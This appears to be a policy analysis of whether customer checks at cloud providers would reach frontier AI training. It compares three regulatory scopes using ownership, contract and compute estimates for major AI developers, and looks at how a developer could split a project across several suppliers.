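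A developer that plans its own site can also design it around its own work. OpenAI has agreed to let Georgia Power cut power to the Effingham campus by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. OpenAI could pause a training run during those cuts more easily than it could stop answering users. A cloud company with many customers in one building would find it harder to agree to such cuts.

The cost of chips is the strongest reason for a developer not to own all of its infrastructure. In Anthropic's deals, a gigawatt of chips cost up to $34.5 billion, compared with about $10.6 billion in loans for a gigawatt of data centers. At those prices, a developer that owned its buildings but rented its chips would still be renting about three-quarters of the combined value. Even companies that could afford to buy often prefer to lease. Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance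 sheet, according to The Next Web.

Chips also lose their value much faster than buildings do. A 20-year power contract could span four consecutive five-year chip leases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the Ohio campus as a place where OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation of chips. If a developer leases its chips, the owner is left with whatever they are worth when the lease ends, but the developer has to keep paying rent even if much better chips come out in the second year.

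Renting is also faster, because new campuses take years to build and connect to power. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were taking so long, as Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. With GB200s, a site of that size would have the computing power of roughly 24,000 to 36,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about three to four months. Researchers who use satellite images to find data centers miss many sites this small. If many companies own them, the shortage of large sites will also give regulators more suppliers to find.

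### Three outcomes for 2028

These pressures could lead to several arrangements by about 2028. The table lists three, each with a sign that would let outsiders recognize it.

| Outcome | Who runs the machines | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rented from clouds | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Developers' cloud bills stay larger than their payments for leased chips and buildings |
| Mostly leased but operated by the developer | The developer | Lease payments overtake cloud bills, and site operators' contracts cover only buildings and repairs |
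| Mostly owned | The developer | Developers' spending on property and equipment reaches tens of billions of dollars a year |

A move to owning chips would be the easiest to spot, because a single gigawatt of them would cost Anthropic about 70 times what it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic expects capital expenditures and other commitments, including leases, to make up more of its infrastructure investment, but that wording covers both buying and leasing.

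It will be harder to tell whether a developer operates the chips it leases, because its accounts don't show whose staff control the machines. Anthropic's contracts with operators such as Fluidstack would show this if it published enough of them. Job advertisements for people to run clusters at particular sites would be weaker evidence.

The three outcomes could also differ by company. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Ohio campus would start with 800 megawatts, and if Georgia's 3.2 gigawatts arrived in five equal yearly steps, the first would add about 0.64 gigawatts in 2028. Even if both projects were on time and OpenAI ran every machine itself, the two campuses would supply about 1.4 gigawatts by the end of 2028, less than OpenAI was already renting at the end of 2025. Unless it has other large sites on the way, OpenAI will still get most of its computing from cloud companies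 at the end of 2028.

Anthropic could move sooner, but much of its future capacity depends on other companies. *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter post by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 24% of the total obligations it reported at the time, depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, so outsiders may not know for a year or more whether most of the capacity will arrive.

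Anthropic could lose some of its current capacity before then. Its two agreements with SpaceX are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end them, starting in January 2027 for the first and March for the second. If SpaceX gave notice on both as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose all of the chips by the end of May. Few of the conditional projects would be ready by then, so Anthropic would probably have to ask the large clouds for more capacity.

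## How much frontier training a customer check would reach

A rule adopted today would apply to the suppliers developers use now, although developers may leave rented clouds by 2028. How much training the rule reached would depend on which companies had to check their customers.

Scope A, the narrowest version, puts the duty on hyperscalers that rent to outside customers, which in practice means Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Scope B extends it to any separate company that supplies or operates a developer's chips, including neoclouds, SpaceX and companies that only lease out chips. Scope C covers any operator above a certain size, even one that supplies only itself. Suppose that the United States adopts the rule, and that it applies to American companies everywhere and to foreign companies at their American sites.

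### Eight developers under three scopes

In the table, "covered" means nearly all of a developer's known compute comes from companies that must report it. "Partly" means these companies supply enough for a training run like the developer's recent ones, but the developer could also train elsewhere. "Not covered" means that, as far as outsiders know, these companies supply too little for such a run.

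| Developer | Scope A | Scope B | Scope C | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Rents nearly everything, mostly from hyperscalers |
| Anthropic | Partly | Covered | Covered | Rents nearly everything, but much of it from SpaceX |
| Google | Not covered | Partly | Covered | Owns most of its chips and rents some from SpaceX |
| Meta | Partly | Partly | Covered | Owns most of its chips and rents from four companies |
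| SpaceX | Not covered | Partly | Covered | Runs its own sites, with some leased chips |
| Microsoft | Not covered | Partly | Covered | Owns most of its chips and rents from neoclouds |
| Amazon | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No known outside supplier |
| Mistral | Partly | Partly | Partly | Latest host unknown; has used a French cloud |

Anthropic moves up a category under scope B because about 38% of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to SpaceX. Amazon and Google would still identify Anthropic under scope A, but they couldn't account for the computing it does elsewhere.

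Google's rating under scope B depends on its contract for 110,000 SpaceX GPUs, which began in October. Epoch AI puts them at around 280,000 H100-equivalents, so Google could train a Gemini model on them, although it hasn't said it will. SpaceX may still rent about 20,000 H100s from Oracle, the cluster it used for Grok 2. A run the size of Grok 4 would take about two years on those chips, so they don't change SpaceX's rating under scope A. Scope B would mainly add the companies that lease chips to SpaceX. Those companies could confirm who the tenant was but would have no record of chip-hours.

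Scope C covers all seven American developers, but five of them would largely be reporting on themselves, and nobody independent would verify the reports. The size limit also needs to be chosen carefully. The revoked 2023 order set its limit for clusters at about 100,000 H100s, three times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs.

All three scopes would probably miss the eight leading Chinese developers, since none has a recent model confirmed to have been trained on an American company's cloud. If they were counted, scope C would cover seven of 16 developers. A rule could reach further by following the chips instead of the companies. The November export rule applies to covered American chips wherever they are, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule still applies if a data center later changes how it uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing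 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A customer check built the same way could cover Tencent's rented cluster in Japan, but not a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

### Counting runs and chips instead of companies

Scope A fully covers only one of the eight developers, but it covers a much larger share of training runs. Some public evidence exists about the chips or hosts used to train 15 large models that these developers released in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably trained seven of them on capacity rented from hyperscalers (GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude 4 and Claude Fable 5). Google, Meta and xAI trained five on their own machines (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 3 and Grok 4).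 The hosts of GPT-5.3-Codex, Mistral Large 3 and Microsoft's MAI-1-preview are unknown.

Scope A therefore reaches between seven and ten of the 15 runs, or 47% to 67%. Scope B reaches at least eight, because OpenAI must have rented the chips for GPT-5.3-Codex from someone. OpenAI's frequent releases strongly affect these shares, since it made six of the 15 models. If the count includes only the latest known model from each of the eight developers, scope A probably reaches two, Astra and Fable 5, and possibly two more.

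For compute, the starting point is the 48% of the five largest American labs' capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rented in December 2025. CoreWeave received at most about 3% of OpenAI's spending directly, so scope A leaves out up to 0.052 million:

(2.933 − 0.052) ÷ 6.127 ≈ 47%

The two scopes were almost identical then, but they have probably separated since. Suppose again that OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity grew fourfold in 2026 and the other three labs' threefold. OpenAI would end the year with 6.97 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic with 4.76 million, and all five labs with 21.31 million. In the third quarter, CoreWeave accounted for at most 9% of OpenAI's compute spending, and hyperscalers for at most 62% of Anthropic's. Applying those limits to capacity gives:

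scope A = (0.91 × 6.97 + 0.62 × 4.76) ÷ 21.31 ≈ 44%

scope B = (6.97 + 4.76) ÷ 21.31 ≈ 55%

These figures are only illustrative. The scope A figure may be a little low, because SpaceX's share of Anthropic's bill is probably larger than its share of Anthropic's computing.

| Measure | Scope A | Scope B | Scope C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fully covered | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Developers at least partly covered | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
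| Latest known run of each developer | 2–4 of 8 | 2–4 of 8 | 7–8 of 8 |
| Known runs, 2025 and 2026 | 7–10 of 15 | 8–10 of 15 | 14–15 of 15 |
| Five labs' compute, end of 2025 | 47% | 48% | 100% |
| Five labs' compute, end of 2026 (illustrative) | 44% | 55% | 100% |

Scope A covers an eighth of the developers, just under half of the compute or as much as two-thirds of recent runs, depending on the measure. Compute is the best measure for a government worried about the largest projects. A government that wants to know who is capable of frontier training should look at the share of developers covered. Partial coverage may be enough for that purpose, because a single supplier can identify the customer.

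The compute figures leave out Chinese developers. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch AI started with the five American labs because its researchers know that industry better, and that the leading Chinese labs also count as frontier developers. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of these had been used for frontier work, scope A would have covered 40% of the compute and scope C 86%.

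### Why the sources disagree

A rule for hyperscalers may reach less training than their 71% share of the world's AI chips suggests. A third of the 15 known training runs took place on the developer's own machines, and three hyperscalers account for only 31% of what Anthropic has promised to pay. *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*, an article in the data center trade publication DCD, suggests that Anthropic may spread its spending further.

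These sources differ mainly because they measure different things. Ownership counts don't show how companies use the chips, records of training runs cover only some of the chips at a single point in time, and contracts mostly concern the future.

| Question | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where did a developer train a model? | A statement by the developer that names the host | Many developers no longer publish one |
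| Does the developer own its chips? | Its accounts | They don't show who operates leased chips |
| How much compute does it use? | Estimates based on disclosed power | Much weaker for labs inside larger companies |
| Who could host a frontier run? | Counts of chips by owner | They don't show spare capacity or networks |
| Who will supply it in two years? | Signed contracts with financing in place | Capacity may arrive late or not at all |
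| Which chips did a Chinese developer use? | Analysis of the model's weights | It doesn't show the owner or the country |

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, though the company hasn't confirmed this in its model cards or technical reports. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro match training on Nvidia chips, and for that model they are better evidence than the press reports. DeepSeek may still have used Huawei chips for other work.

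Company filings are more reliable than press reports, but one company's filings can leave out important suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships. Both sides named only four of them: Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Eight were named only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the other company's filings, and two in neither. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't mention it.

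A regulator that relied on the prospectus would miss that contract, but the omission might not matter much for training. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* says the capacity is for work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, not on AI chips. A list of suppliers can therefore leave out some of a developer's computing and still include companies that host no training.

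### How far errors could move the answer

For training runs, the three unknown hosts create a 20-point range under scope A. The compute estimates have several other sources of error.

The delay between buying a chip and using it mainly affects the estimates for Google and Meta, because those estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI assumes that between 55% and 87% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, and between 62% and 90% of Meta's. The five labs' rented share would be about 44% if both companies were at the top of those ranges, and 52% if both were at the bottom. Evidence on the delay is thin. CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks in 2025, but overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200s for months early that year.

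Rented chips are also easy to count twice, once for their owner and once for the company renting them. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, including 280,000 at Colossus 1 that Anthropic was renting. The illustration for the end of 2026 triples SpaceX's earlier capacity, to 1.85 million. Using instead the 1.1 million that Epoch AI thinks SpaceX kept for itself in mid-2026 would raise the share under scope B from 55% to 57%.

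The definition of a supplier has a similar effect. Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 GPUs. If a leasing company owned all of them, counting them would raise scope B's share at the end of 2025 from 48% to 52%, even though the company couldn't measure their use.

All of these shares combine inference with research and training. Research uses roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI and 1 million at Google DeepMind. If Anthropic used 60% of its chips for research, and Meta's and SpaceX's labs each used between a third and two-thirds of theirs, 44% to 51% of research computing would be rented. These inputs are partly guesses, but the estimate does not suggest that including inference badly distorted the shares above.

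If the errors in the capacity estimates, including the delay, are independent, they give a range of roughly 39% to 56% for the rented share at the end of 2025. A range of 35% to 60% seems reasonable for both scope A and scope B, since it allows a few more points for shared errors and unclear definitions, but this widening is a judgment rather than a statistical result. Even with the wider range, it is very unlikely that the labs rented nearly all of their computing from hyperscalers, or hardly any of it.

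### One project at three suppliers

A developer that uses several suppliers may stay below the threshold at each one. Anthropic is too large to do this, but a smaller developer could. Reflection, for example, appears to rent about 18,000 GB300s. Suppose a developer of the same size rented 6,000 from each of three companies for a four-month project and ran them at 40% of their peak speed. It might do experiments at one, the main training run at another, and later stages and tests at the third.

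| | Each supplier | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Operations in four months | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| When the total passes 10^26 | Not during the project | Day 64 |

Each supplier would see only 63% of the threshold, although the whole project used almost twice the threshold. With the early warnings that Egan and Heim propose, each supplier would notice around day 96 that the customer had reached half the threshold, but it would learn nothing about the customer's use of the other two suppliers.

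A regulator that received all three records could see the total pass 10^26 on day 64, about two months before the project ended. To match the records, it would need suppliers to verify the customer's identity while the customer's usage was still well below the threshold. If suppliers had to report every customer above 10^25 operations, all three reports would be due by day 20. Suppliers would then have to check many more customers. Sending the reports to a regulator would probably raise fewer antitrust problems than sharing them with competitors. The total would show how much computing the developer used, but not whether all of it went into one model.

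The November export rule is harder to evade by splitting work because it limits how much computing power Chinese customers can use at once. The limit equals about 760 H100s, while training DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about 5,600. A Chinese developer would have to spread a similar run across at least eight data centers to stay below the limit at each. But the rule treats linked data centers as one, so it might still apply if the eight were connected for a single training run.

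Published accounts of training give little reason to expect a developer to split its main training run across rival clouds. A single company can train a model across several data centers. Google had already described doing this for Gemini Ultra when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large AI systems required chips in one place, so their claim was too strong. Microsoft has since linked sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. But each company used its own sites and network, and three competing clouds would have to cooperate closely to offer the same thing to one customer.

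Dividing a project by stage is much easier, and Meta did it when it fine-tuned Llama 2 partly on other companies' clouds. Reinforcement learning also suits this approach, because separate groups of chips can generate the model's trial answers with little communication. Splitting bank deposits to avoid reports is a crime, and a similar ban could apply to computing. But prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because a shortage of chips already gives developers a good reason to use several suppliers.

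### The case for relying on the premise

The premise could be good enough to base policy on even if only about half true. Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon are well known for training large models on their own machines, so a regulator could question them directly. Customer checks are most useful for finding developers that nobody is watching, and new developers usually have to rent theirs, as xAI did from Oracle and Reflection does from SpaceX.

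The cost of chips explains why. Renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, while building a data center that could finish the run in 90 days would cost about $1.7 billion. Few start-ups could raise enough to build one before they had a successful model.

The suppliers are also few enough for a regulator to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least nine between them, and Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer companies able to supply frontier developers than there are banks. A regulator could start with those nine and add others as they win large contracts.

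Renting also seems to be growing. Based on the medians of Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 41% of the five labs' compute at the end of 2024 and 48% a year later. The 2024 estimates are rougher, so part of the increase could be an error, but there is no sign of a decline.

### The case against relying on it

Customer checks are most certain to identify OpenAI and Anthropic, which every regulator already knows about. Nvidia's annual report says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. If even Nvidia, which sells chips to the cloud providers, knows who is using them, an identity check at those providers would add almost nothing.

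Governments have a greater need for reliable information about what the known developers are doing. No outside supplier could provide it for about half of the five labs' computing. A rule limited to outside customers might also encourage developers to bring more work in-house, although the paperwork would cost little compared with a new data center.

Cheaper training weakens the argument that new developers must rent chips. DeepSeek bought its own when it was still small, and renting chips for a final training run like V4-Pro's would cost only about $14 million. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch more projects like this but also cover many more customers and suppliers.

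For finding unknown developers, the threshold may therefore matter more than the choice between scopes A and B. With a threshold of 10^26, scope B would probably have identified xAI in 2024 and would identify Reflection today. It could have missed DeepSeek even if the company had rented every chip for V4-Pro from Amazon, because the whole project, including experiments, probably took fewer than 4 × 10^25 operations.
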